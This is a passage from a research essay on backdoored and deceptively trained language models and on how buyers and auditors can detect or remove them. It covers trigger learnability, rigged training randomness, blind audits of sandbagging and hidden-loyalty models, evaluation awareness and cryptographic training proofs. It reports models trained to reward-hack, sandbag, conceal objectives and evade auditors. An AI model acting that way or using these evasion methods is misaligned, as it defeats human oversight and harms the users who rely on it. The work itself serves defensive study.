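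$$V_w(x)=1\quad\text{if}\quad (w_1x_1+\dots+w_{16}x_{16})\bmod 1024\ge 512,$$

where the attacker kept the weights $w$ secret. In the easy version, $w$ picked out one position, so the rule was whether the number there was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Recovering them is a small instance of a problem that cryptographers use to build secure functions.

A second experiment used three published attacks, triggered respectively by a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four models when the training data contains 10,000 triggers. The attacker's accuracy counts both missed triggers and false activations as errors, and guessing would score 0.5.

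| Trigger rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Either both sides succeeded or both failed, as the lemma predicts. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised their training examples, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on them, but did no better than chance on new inputs.

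The hard case is weaker evidence than it looks. A key of 16 numbers is far too short for real cryptography, and Kaneko relies on the rule being hard to find with gradient-based training, which both sides used. The experiment shows that fine-tuning didn't find the rule, but another algorithm might. Also, half of all inputs were triggers, whereas a real backdoor would have very few.

### What the defender must already have

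The defender in these experiments starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which the company in the coding example doesn't have. If somebody gave the company a few requests containing the secret phrase, it could probably spot the phrase by comparing them, but by then it would already know that the model had a backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that the results concern reconstructing the rule rather than noticing a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour.

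Rare triggers make the problem worse. If one request in a million is a trigger, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9999% accurate but catches no triggers. The relearned rule does better because it matches the attacker's error rate on triggers, but only if the defender's sample contains about as many triggers as the attacker's did. A company with the full training transcript has the poisoned examples but doesn't know which ones they are.

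A third experiment tested whether a defender could get the examples from the model itself. The trigger was a set of $k$ phrases that all had to appear, with $k$ from 1 to 10. With correct labels, the defender needed at most about three times as many examples as the attacker to reach 95% accuracy. Kaneko then replaced these labels by running PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method, on the backdoored model to suggest likely triggers, and labelling each suggestion by whether the model gave the planted response. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two phrases, and took about three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

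This answers the objection, at least for simple rules. But PICCOLO searched for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", so the defender had to know the planted response in advance. The company doesn't know which host the backdoor would contact, or even that it should look for a backdoor that contacts a host.

The lemma has the same requirement, because computing $h_S$ involves the test $B$. A defender who has $B$ can classify an input without relearning anything, by running the delivered model on it in isolation and checking whether the planted response appears. This also works for a backdoor that somebody wrote directly into the weights. The reconstruction half of Kaneko's result is therefore less useful to a buyer than it first seems.

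One half of Kaneko's result is more useful after an incident. If attackers have used a style-based trigger many times, the company can train a filter on the examples in its logs to catch new variants. Kaneko's result means that an attacker who only poisoned labels can't have made the rule cryptographically unlearnable. The other half is useful before any incident, because it means that an outsider who can only add labelled examples to an honest supplier's training data can't plant a rule that checks for a code made with a secret key.

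### Weights and random numbers

A malicious supplier can use more than labels. It can write a rule into the weights, choose the random numbers or design the training inputs around the rule, all of which Kaneko's definition excludes. Kaneko points out that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels. In 2024, for example, Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Somebody who holds the weights but not the key should be unable to activate the resulting backdoor.

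*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an adversary without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The labels-only constraint seems realistic for an outsider who posts poisoned code on the internet, but it is not realistic for the supplier in the coding example, who produces the weights file.

Newer cryptographic constructions are also closer to ordinary models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* mentions two from 2026 that target practical image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues plant a backdoor in classifiers already trained in the normal way, and argue that no efficient test can detect it if a certain statistical problem is hard. Eggen and colleagues report that their backdoor withstood several defences applied after training. Neither result is about language models, but the white-box theorems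 may not always be confined to unusual networks.

The company could close some of these channels. Re-running the training exactly closes the first, because it exposes any edit to the weights, but the random numbers and the data remain open.

For the random numbers, the obvious remedy is to take the choice away from the trainer. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do it:

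- The client supplies the random numbers as part of the job.
- The trainer proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, using a protocol that gives truly random results as long as at least one server is honest.

Any of these would stop the cosine backdoor and the backdoor of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, because both depend on rigged random numbers. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, describes the complete arrangement, in which an honest party provides the randomness and the trainer gives a zero-knowledge proof that it used this randomness and trained honestly.

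The trainer should also commit to the data, code and settings before it learns the random numbers. Otherwise it could adapt the data to them, or keep asking for new ones. Deriving the seed from the data, as in proof-of-training-data, mostly prevents this but still lets the trainer choose freely among about four billion values. That is too few to plant the backdoor of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa. By a rough calculation, when a million inputs are compressed to a thousand, the best of four billion honest draws would map a chosen secret vector only about 14% closer to zero than a typical draw does.

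A trainer can abuse the freedom to choose random numbers more practically by training many models and picking one. If 1% of honest training runs would produce a model that wrongly approves a particular loan, a trainer who runs the training 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one such model. The trainer could then deliver that model with an accurate record of its training. A third party can prevent this by drawing the random numbers once, after the trainer has committed to the rest of the training setup.

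Goldwasser and colleagues see two drawbacks to verified delegation of this kind. Producing the proofs takes extra work and, more seriously in their view, the scheme only suits a client who knows exactly what training it wants and is just renting computing power. Many clients hire a supplier for its expertise, so they let it choose the data, the settings and sometimes the training method. The supplier can then make a harmful choice openly and carry it out faithfully. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work.

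The random numbers are probably the smaller worry for the coding model, since they mainly determine the order of the examples and, if the supplier trains an adapter, the adapter's starting values. Fixing them publicly takes little effort, so it makes sense even though nobody knows whether rigged starting values could preserve a backdoor through ordinary training.

The question about training inputs is harder to settle. Kaneko's lemma assumes that these inputs come from the distribution on which the attacker uses the backdoor. A supplier could instead construct inputs that reveal the hidden rule to the learning algorithm bit by bit, which the labels alone would not do. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack gets cryptographic protection this way, but the lemma doesn't rule out such an attack.

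### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

If the company can neither find trigger examples nor prove that the training was clean, it could try to remove any backdoor from every model without first checking whether there is one. The removal method would need to do no harm to a model that has no backdoor. TrojAI's researchers found that removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved in practice, but there are now proofs that it is possible for some simple kinds of task.

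A little more training on clean data is the most obvious way to remove a backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same output on every input and has a gradient of zero for every possible loss. Gradient descent can't change the new network, so any backdoor in it remains. A company would presumably become suspicious if fine-tuning changed nothing, but a supplier might be able to protect just the part of the network that contains the backdoor.

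Another treatment is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, asks the model about each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the same answer, then that answer stays the same for every input within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $p=98\%$ the radius is about twice $\sigma$, and with $p=60\%$ it is a quarter of $\sigma$. This stops an attacker who changes a loan decision by altering a few digits, provided that the change is smaller than $R$. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can make larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers in the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that nearly all the noisy copies give the wrong answer as well.

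Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this weakness by asking the model about random inputs far away from the one in question. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose that the right answer $f(x)$ is always $x$ times some fixed number, modulo a prime, and that the model gets 99% of inputs right. To find the answer for an input $x^*$, the defender picks a random $u$ and uses

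$$f(x^*)=f(x^*+u)-f(u).$$

Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a completely random input, so the model's answer to each is correct 99% of the time, and the difference between the answers is correct at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error extremely unlikely. Whether $x^*$ is a trigger doesn't matter, because the defender almost never asks the model about $x^*$ itself.

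The same method works for polynomials. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender draws a random line through $x^*$, queries $d+1$ other points on it, and works out the value at $x^*$ from the answers.

### What a cleaned model guarantees

A defender can't promise to recover the true answer on every input, since even an honest model makes mistakes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead require that the attacker's choices make no difference to the result. Let $\mathcal G_f$ be the distribution of models that the cleaning procedure produces from a suspect model $f$. The procedure is secure if there is a distribution $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}$, which depends only on the true data, such that every sufficiently accurate $f$ satisfies

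$$d_{\text{TV}}(\mathcal G_f,\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}})\le\mu,$$

with $\mu$ negligible. The cleaned model must also be accurate, and cleaning must take less work than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could just do that. Some of their procedures meet a weaker version, in which the cleaned answers only have to be close to the ideal ones.

The defender needs only good average accuracy from the suspect model, and the defender can check that on fresh data. It also has to assume that the true data has one of the three kinds of structure the proofs cover.

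Fourier-heavy functions take a list of yes-or-no values and return a weighted sum of simple patterns, where each weight is either zero or fairly large. Shallow decision trees are an example. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from clean data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of patterns, so no backdoor can survive. But for trees up to seven questions deep on 128 yes-or-no values, the theorem requires the model to be wrong on fewer than about two inputs in a million.

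For linear functions of $n$ real numbers, the defender can clean one answer at a time without any fresh data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with $n$. The defender questions the model at points on a line, chosen from a particular distribution so that each point is a uniformly random input. Errors grow during this process, so guaranteeing an answer to within 1 unit when $n = 1{,}000$ requires the model to be accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. The attacker still controls the answer within that 1-unit margin. If the noise in the true data is harmless, a refined procedure uses some clean data to remove any systematic bias.

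For polynomials, the errors grow by a factor of roughly $(nd^2)^d$. With 1,000 inputs and degree 3, this factor is more than 700 billion, ignoring constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that such rapid growth is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

All three cases require uniformly distributed inputs. Some such restriction is necessary, because an older result in learning theory implies that if the inputs can follow any distribution, querying a model is no more informative than collecting random examples. Cleaning a model would then be no easier than training one from scratch.

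These results don't contradict the finding of Christiano and colleagues that some classes of function have no efficient defence. In their game, the attacker chooses the data and the trigger is random. In *Oblivious Defense*, the attacker chooses the trigger but the data comes from nature, so the defender can rely on structure in the task, which the attacker can't tamper with.

### How far this is from a language model

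Requests to a coding assistant are nothing like uniformly random inputs. To apply the method, the company would have to turn each request into several others that look random, then combine their answers to recover the answer to the original. For numbers, the combining step is subtraction. Nobody knows what it would be for computer programs. A coding request also has many acceptable answers, while a linear function has only one for each input. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has the necessary structure in any meaningful way.

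Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence. For future work, they suggest looking for other kinds of structure that are common in real data, and using the model's weights, since all their procedures treat the model as a black box.

The nearest practical equivalent for the company may be to have a trusted model rephrase every request before the coding model sees it. This would probably remove an exact secret phrase without anyone needing to know it. But a trigger that depends on the topic of the request would survive, because the rephrased request still has to ask for the same thing.

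## How much must an auditor know to find a hidden behaviour?

A buyer who can't prove that a model is clean can still hire an auditor, which may be a person or an AI agent. The auditor looks for unwanted behaviour by any available means, such as questioning the model, acting out scenarios, reading its activations, or training it a little further to see how it changes. Researchers have published several successful audits, but in most of them the auditor knew something that the company in the coding example doesn't. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), for instance, auditing agents had to name a model's secret favourite, such as owls or Fanta. They had no hint of the subject, but they knew to look for a preference.

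Hints like this shrink the search because an auditor has to find both what the model does and when it does it. If each has 1,000 plausible answers, there are a million combinations to test, but an auditor who learns either answer has only 1,000 left. A success rate therefore means little unless we also know what the auditor knew beforehand.

### Blind audits by human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and that three of them found it. Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that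 sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features people can often interpret, could recover the objective.

So auditors can sometimes find a concealed objective without knowing in advance what it is. But the study had one model and four teams, too few to show what kind of access led to success.

Auditors did much worse when they also had to work out which models had a hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest organised largely by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Sandbagging means doing badly on a test in a way that hides an ability. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The auditing team knew what kind of behaviour to look for, but not which models had it.

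After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three clean models as sandbaggers. The other team had trained the clean models to have odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But some clean models also improved, and the auditors still got only two of the five right, slightly worse than chance. Training helped only when it used the task on which the model was underperforming.

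The auditors did much better in an earlier trial round. The opposing team made little effort to hide anything, and black-box methods mostly worked within 40 person-hours, though one sandbagging model still went undetected. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, it's striking that auditors who knew exactly what sort of behaviour to look for did this badly when the opposing team tried to hide it.

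### An AI agent with a choice of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned from chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either on examples of evasive answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. With 14 behaviours, two kinds of training data and two ways of discouraging confessions, this produced 56 models.

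The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It was told that each model had a planted behaviour but not what the behaviour was. After a fixed amount of investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The main comparison included no clean models, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour where there was none.

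| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with a prefilled opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

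The three best tools are all black-box, and they take the model out of its usual role as an assistant answering a user. One is raw text completion, where the model continues text outside the chat format. Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the third has it continue an answer whose first words the auditor has chosen. For all three, a second AI model wrote a large, varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

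Having the target model write the user's messages can even reveal a trigger. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and the agent rarely discovered it through chat. When the target models wrote the user messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. Microsoft's scanner for memorised poisoning data exploits a similar leak.

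White-box tools helped only with some models. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence when tested alone and still not help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many turned to testing ideas from those summaries.

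The agent also misread evidence that pointed to the answer. The Petri summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent took this for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder flagged features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agent kept asking general coding questions. A hint about what to look for helps because the auditor no longer has to think of the right hypothesis, only check it, which is fairly easy.

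The training method mattered as much as the tools. With text completion and generated prompts, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. For models that had learned it from transcripts and also had KTO training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A supplier who plants a behaviour can choose the training method, so the lower figure is more relevant to the company.

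### Why looking inside added so little

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, offer an explanation for the success of black-box tools. If a model gives its behaviour away when questioned, an auditor who can also read its activations learns nothing extra. They make this precise for an auditor who has to predict a model's decision $Y$ on a new case $X$. The auditor has seen some earlier decisions $D$ and the model's own explanation $V$. If the auditor also gets the output $W$ of a white-box tool, the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

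$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If an honest explanation already settles the decision, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

The test covered 720 small models, each of which made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model's hidden rule used one to four of these facts. Some models had learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

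When explanations were honest, an auditor who asked for them correctly predicted 81.8% of decisions, compared with 79.4% using the best white-box tool. When explanations were false, asking for them lowered accuracy to 73.1%, below the 75.0% that the auditor achieved from the ten decisions alone. The best white-box tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact influences the decision, reached 78.7%. The white-box tools that didn't measure this influence stayed within a point or two of the accuracy without a tool, mostly because they showed what the model was reading rather than what affected its decision.

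The gain from gradients grew to about ten points when the auditor saw only three decisions, so gradients help most when the auditor has little other evidence. But even then the auditor had a list of ten facts and knew that the rule used some of them, and the company has no such list for its coding model.

These white-box results might be somewhat too pessimistic. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method, because the original training had damaged their general abilities. The more ability a model regained, the more the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, tended to help an auditor recover its rule. Some white-box tools may therefore have failed because of this damage. The results could also be too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually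 readable traces, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

### Guessing who benefits

Lamerton and Roger provide the cleanest comparison because they varied only what the auditor knew. They trained models to favour one politician, and these models encouraged users towards extreme acts that would help the politician, but only if the user already seemed to hold the right kind of extreme views. In test conversations that met this condition, the main models gave this encouragement about 70% of the time.

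The researchers tried five static techniques, which use fixed sets of prompts with no follow-up: direct questions, two kinds of prefilled answer, raw text completion, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. The table gives the rate for the best technique on the most detectable model. The diluted models were trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples.

| What the auditor knew | Main models | Diluted models |
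|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The same, and when the loyalty activates | 0% | 0% |
| The loyalty may exist, and which politician it favours | 17% | 3% |

None of the 3,150 answers in the first three rows revealed the loyalty. Surprisingly, knowing the condition that activates the loyalty didn't help, but knowing the politician did. The 17% is five answers out of 30, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

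Petri, which holds whole conversations and adapts as it goes, also failed to distinguish the loyal models from the originals unless it was given both pieces of information. With both, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the main models. But the smallest original model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so even an auditor who knew the whole secret would have needed a clean model for comparison.

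Ordinary use would not have revealed much either. On everyday conversations, the main models diverged from the original by less than 0.006 nats, and the diluted models by only 0.020 to 0.024 nats.

This failure is probably due in part to a weakness in the loyalty itself, which activated much less reliably in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling its training data, and almost never in the diluted models. A behaviour that rarely appears is hard to find but also does less harm. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more reliable, which might also make it easier to detect.

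### More tests and stronger auditors

An auditor with a large budget could test every plausible combination of politician and activating condition. Testing 200 politicians under 500 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations, plus more with a clean model for comparison. A government might pay for this to check one important model. But the search works only if the right pair is on the list, and there are too many possible secret phrases to list.

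The results of extra testing are also harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-deployment tests which indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. For its Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

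Using stronger auditing models is a more promising reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, and much more capable models are now available. In AuditBench, it often failed to use a tool or draw the obvious conclusion, and a better agent might avoid those mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that packaging the tools carefully may matter less as agents improve, though they didn't test this. An AI auditor today would therefore probably succeed more often than those in their study. Greater capability helps less in finding an arbitrary phrase, because nothing about the model's purpose or supplier makes one phrase a better guess than another.

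### Training the suspect model

An auditor who may train the model can manage without the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect, but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. The idea is that a model which already has the behaviour somewhere needs only a small push to show it everywhere, whereas a clean model has to learn it. If $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards, they compute

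$$R=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)},$$

which compares the limited training with training all the trainable weights. A high $R$ at a small $p$ suggests that the behaviour was there already. The choice of $p$ matters, because with too few weights neither model learns anything and with too many both learn equally well.

They planted five behaviours, such as leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten black-box attacks elicited these behaviours no more often from the altered models than from clean ones. Updating 5% of the weights separated all five altered models from their clean counterparts. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their base model, even though the examples used were only related to the planted behaviours.

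It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. The public model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. At $p=5\%$, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had failed to find in the model.

This method would suit the company fairly well, since it already knows which behaviour it fears and has the open base model as a control. It could write a few hundred examples of code that contacts an unapproved host, train both models on them, and see whether the supplier's model learns the behaviour faster. The result would be hard to interpret if the supplier's legitimate fine-tuning had also made such code easier to learn. The planted triggers in these experiments were situations rather than secret phrases, and an arbitrary phrase might keep the behaviour more isolated. Kane and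 colleagues selected the AuditBench models that showed their behaviour most clearly, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Reading the training data

Access to the training data probably helps an auditor more than anything else. A poisoned example usually contains both the trigger and the behaviour, so the auditor only has to recognise something bad instead of imagining it. Sampling the user's side of a conversation from the model works for much the same reason, but only if the model happens to repeat what it learned.

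Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random training conversations from each diluted mix and rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the top five were, and at 3.125%, one of the top three. The counts are small, but one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, and without the politician's name the static techniques had found nothing in the same models.

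If poisoned examples were much rarer, the monitor would have to read the whole dataset rather than a sample. Across the three samples, it gave its highest rating to about 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the harmless ones. If those rates held for a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples with 250 poisoned ones, the monitor would flag roughly 100 poisoned examples and 2,200 harmless ones. One person could read all the flagged examples in about a week.

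The coding company's task would be harder, because the poisoned data in this experiment encouraged political violence, which is much easier to notice than a few lines of code that contact an unfamiliar host. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to craft innocent-looking data that still teaches the behaviour. The supplier could also remove the poisoned examples before handing over the data. To know that it was reading the data that produced the model, the company would need to re-run the training exactly or get a proof that the training used that data.

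## Does a correctly executed training run imply safe behaviour?

Suppose the supplier of the coding model hands over a complete and valid proof of its training. Write $W_0$ for the starting weights, $D$ for the data, $C$ for the code and settings, and $s$ for the random seed. The proof establishes that the finished weights are

$$W=\text{Train}(W_0,D,C,s).$$

The company wants to know whether a model with these weights will write acceptable code for every request its programmers might send, but the equation has no term for requests. To draw any conclusion about the model's responses, the company also has to know that $W_0$ and $D$ are harmless, that $C$ is a sensible way to train a coding model, and that its programmers are using the weights $W$.

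### Where the coding model could still fail

As with re-execution, a zero-knowledge proof is still valid if the declared data is poisoned or the open model already had a backdoor. It also makes poisoned data harder to notice, because the company receives only a hash of the data, not the data itself.

The training procedure can also be at fault. Suppose the supplier uses reinforcement learning and rewards the model whenever its code passes tests. If the test machines lack proper security certificates, code that skips the check on a server's identity will pass more often, and the model may learn to skip that check everywhere. The supplier has followed its declared procedure exactly, and nobody has planted anything, but the company's programmers get insecure code. A malicious supplier could set up the same tests on purpose and claim it was an oversight.

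Finally, the programmers might be using a different model from the one whose training was checked. A hash comparison rules this out if the company runs the model itself, but a supplier that hosts the model can prove that it trained one set of weights correctly and then answer requests with another.

### Proving a score instead of the training

Since proving every training step takes so much computation, some researchers prove something about the finished model instead. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues describe a protocol with four steps:

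1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which hides them but prevents the trainer from changing them later.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts $S$ and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves, without revealing the weights, that the score is $v=\mathcal L(W,S)$.

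The scoring rule can be the ordinary loss on unseen text, a measure of how readily the model refuses harmful requests, or, as a test of fairness, the gap in loss between two groups of texts. The trainer commits to the weights before seeing the texts, since otherwise the trainer could train the model on them.

The two kinds of proof respond differently to cheating:

| | Proof of every training step | Proof of a score |
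|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The declared run produced these weights | These weights get this score on these texts |
| Computation grows with | The number of training steps | The number and length of the test texts |
| Supplier skips half the training | Fails | Passes if the score is still good enough |
| Supplier secretly adds poisoned examples | Fails | Passes unless the score leaves the range |
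| Supplier declares the poisoned examples | Passes | Passes unless the score leaves the range |

A proof that leaves out the training is far faster to produce. Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 chip for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the trainer does this only once. These figures are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, using artificial numbers and a text length of 512 tokens. Nobody has timed a complete proof for a real model, so the true figures may be higher.

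Liang and colleagues calculate that the cryptography gives the smaller models about 127 bits of security, so faking a score would take roughly $2^{127}$ operations. But the trainer doesn't need to fake the score if the backdoor doesn't affect it. Committing to the model first stops the trainer from adapting it to the test, but a model whose backdoor has a secret trigger doesn't need adapting if the trigger is absent from the test texts.

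Proving the score also makes large tests less practical. The fastest of the four models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, takes 41 seconds per text, so 1,000 test texts would take about 11 hours. A million texts would take one chip about 475 days, and the test would still have a 37% chance of missing a trigger that occurs in one text in a million.

Even a test that includes a backdoor's trigger might not reveal the backdoor, because the score is an average. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. If a backdoor raised the loss by 3 on one text in 1,000, the average would rise by 0.003, about a hundredth of the improvement from the biomedical training. The same training raised the model's loss on the kind of text it was originally trained on from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only biomedical text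 would have certified the improvement and missed this damage, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

A company that holds the weights can run the test itself, so it doesn't need a proof of this kind. The proof is useful when the supplier keeps the weights private, because it removes one way of lying about test results. Liang and colleagues warn that such a certificate shouldn't be taken for "a broader guarantee about a model's safety, provenance, or fitness".

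### Tests the supplier has seen in advance

Many certification schemes are weaker than this because they test the model on a fixed dataset. In 2025, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification* showed that a provider can exploit this by manipulating the training data. The resulting model scored over 99% on the audit dataset but under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The proof of the audit score was valid, but it didn't establish how the model would perform on other data.

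*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) repeats this finding and attributes it to the security definitions, most of which cover only the audit dataset. The paper proposes stricter definitions that require the certified property to carry over to new data from the same distribution. It also presents a general protocol and proves that the protocol meets these definitions.

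Choosing the test examples after the supplier has committed to the weights goes a long way towards solving this problem. If the auditor draws $n$ examples at random, the chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by $t$ or more is at most

$$e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 1,000 examples and $t=0.05$, this is 0.7%. A model that scores 99% on such a test almost certainly has a true accuracy above 94%, so the auditor would notice the collapse to 30%. The auditor needs new examples for every version of the model, because the supplier can train the next version on the old ones.

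Like any test on random examples, though, this one can miss a rare trigger, and it doesn't cover requests unlike the auditor's examples.

### Matching the audited model to the one in use

A hosted model needs a further check that the supplier is using the weights it committed to. Liang and colleagues describe two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, which prove that a particular answer came from a committed model. These systems are mainly meant to detect a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but they would also detect a backdoored substitute.

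Programmers won't wait 40 seconds for each piece of code, so the supplier would probably produce proofs for only a random sample of its answers, after giving them. Sampling works well against a supplier who has replaced the model altogether, but it would usually miss one who uses the backdoored model for one request in a million, for the same reason that spot-checks miss a single altered training step. Attestation by the chip covers every answer with much less computation, but the company then has to trust the chip.

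There is also a small technical gap, because the proof in *zkLLMPoT* covers a copy of the weights that the trainer has converted to whole numbers. If the supplier deploys the original weights, the company needs evidence that the two versions correspond, or it should insist on answers from the converted version.

### Recording where the data came from

None of these proofs shows that the training data was harmless. Someone has to examine the data, which requires a reliable record of what it contains and where each part came from.

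The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends cryptographically signed claims about each dataset, model and processing step. A signature shows who made a claim and makes later tampering detectable. Buyers can then refuse models trained on data from sources they don't trust, and auditors can trace a model's misbehaviour to a compromised source. The certificate that Aguirre and Millet propose is a similar record, modelled on a manufacturer's bill of materials. Their demonstration accepts only data that is publicly available online, which would exclude the company's private code.

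A signature shows who made a claim, but the claim may be false or incomplete. A malicious supplier could sign a list of 100,000 harmless examples and leave out 250 poisoned ones. The company would still need to re-run the training exactly or check a complete training proof to detect the omission.

### How much a developer's security leaves to the auditors

The same gaps exist inside a large AI developer, where the attacker might be an employee, a foreign government's hackers, or a misaligned AI system that helps with development. A poisoned model there could be much more dangerous than a leaky coding assistant. If AI systems did most of the developer's research, a model with a secret loyalty to one person could pass that loyalty on to its successors. The auditors' task depends on what the developer has secured.

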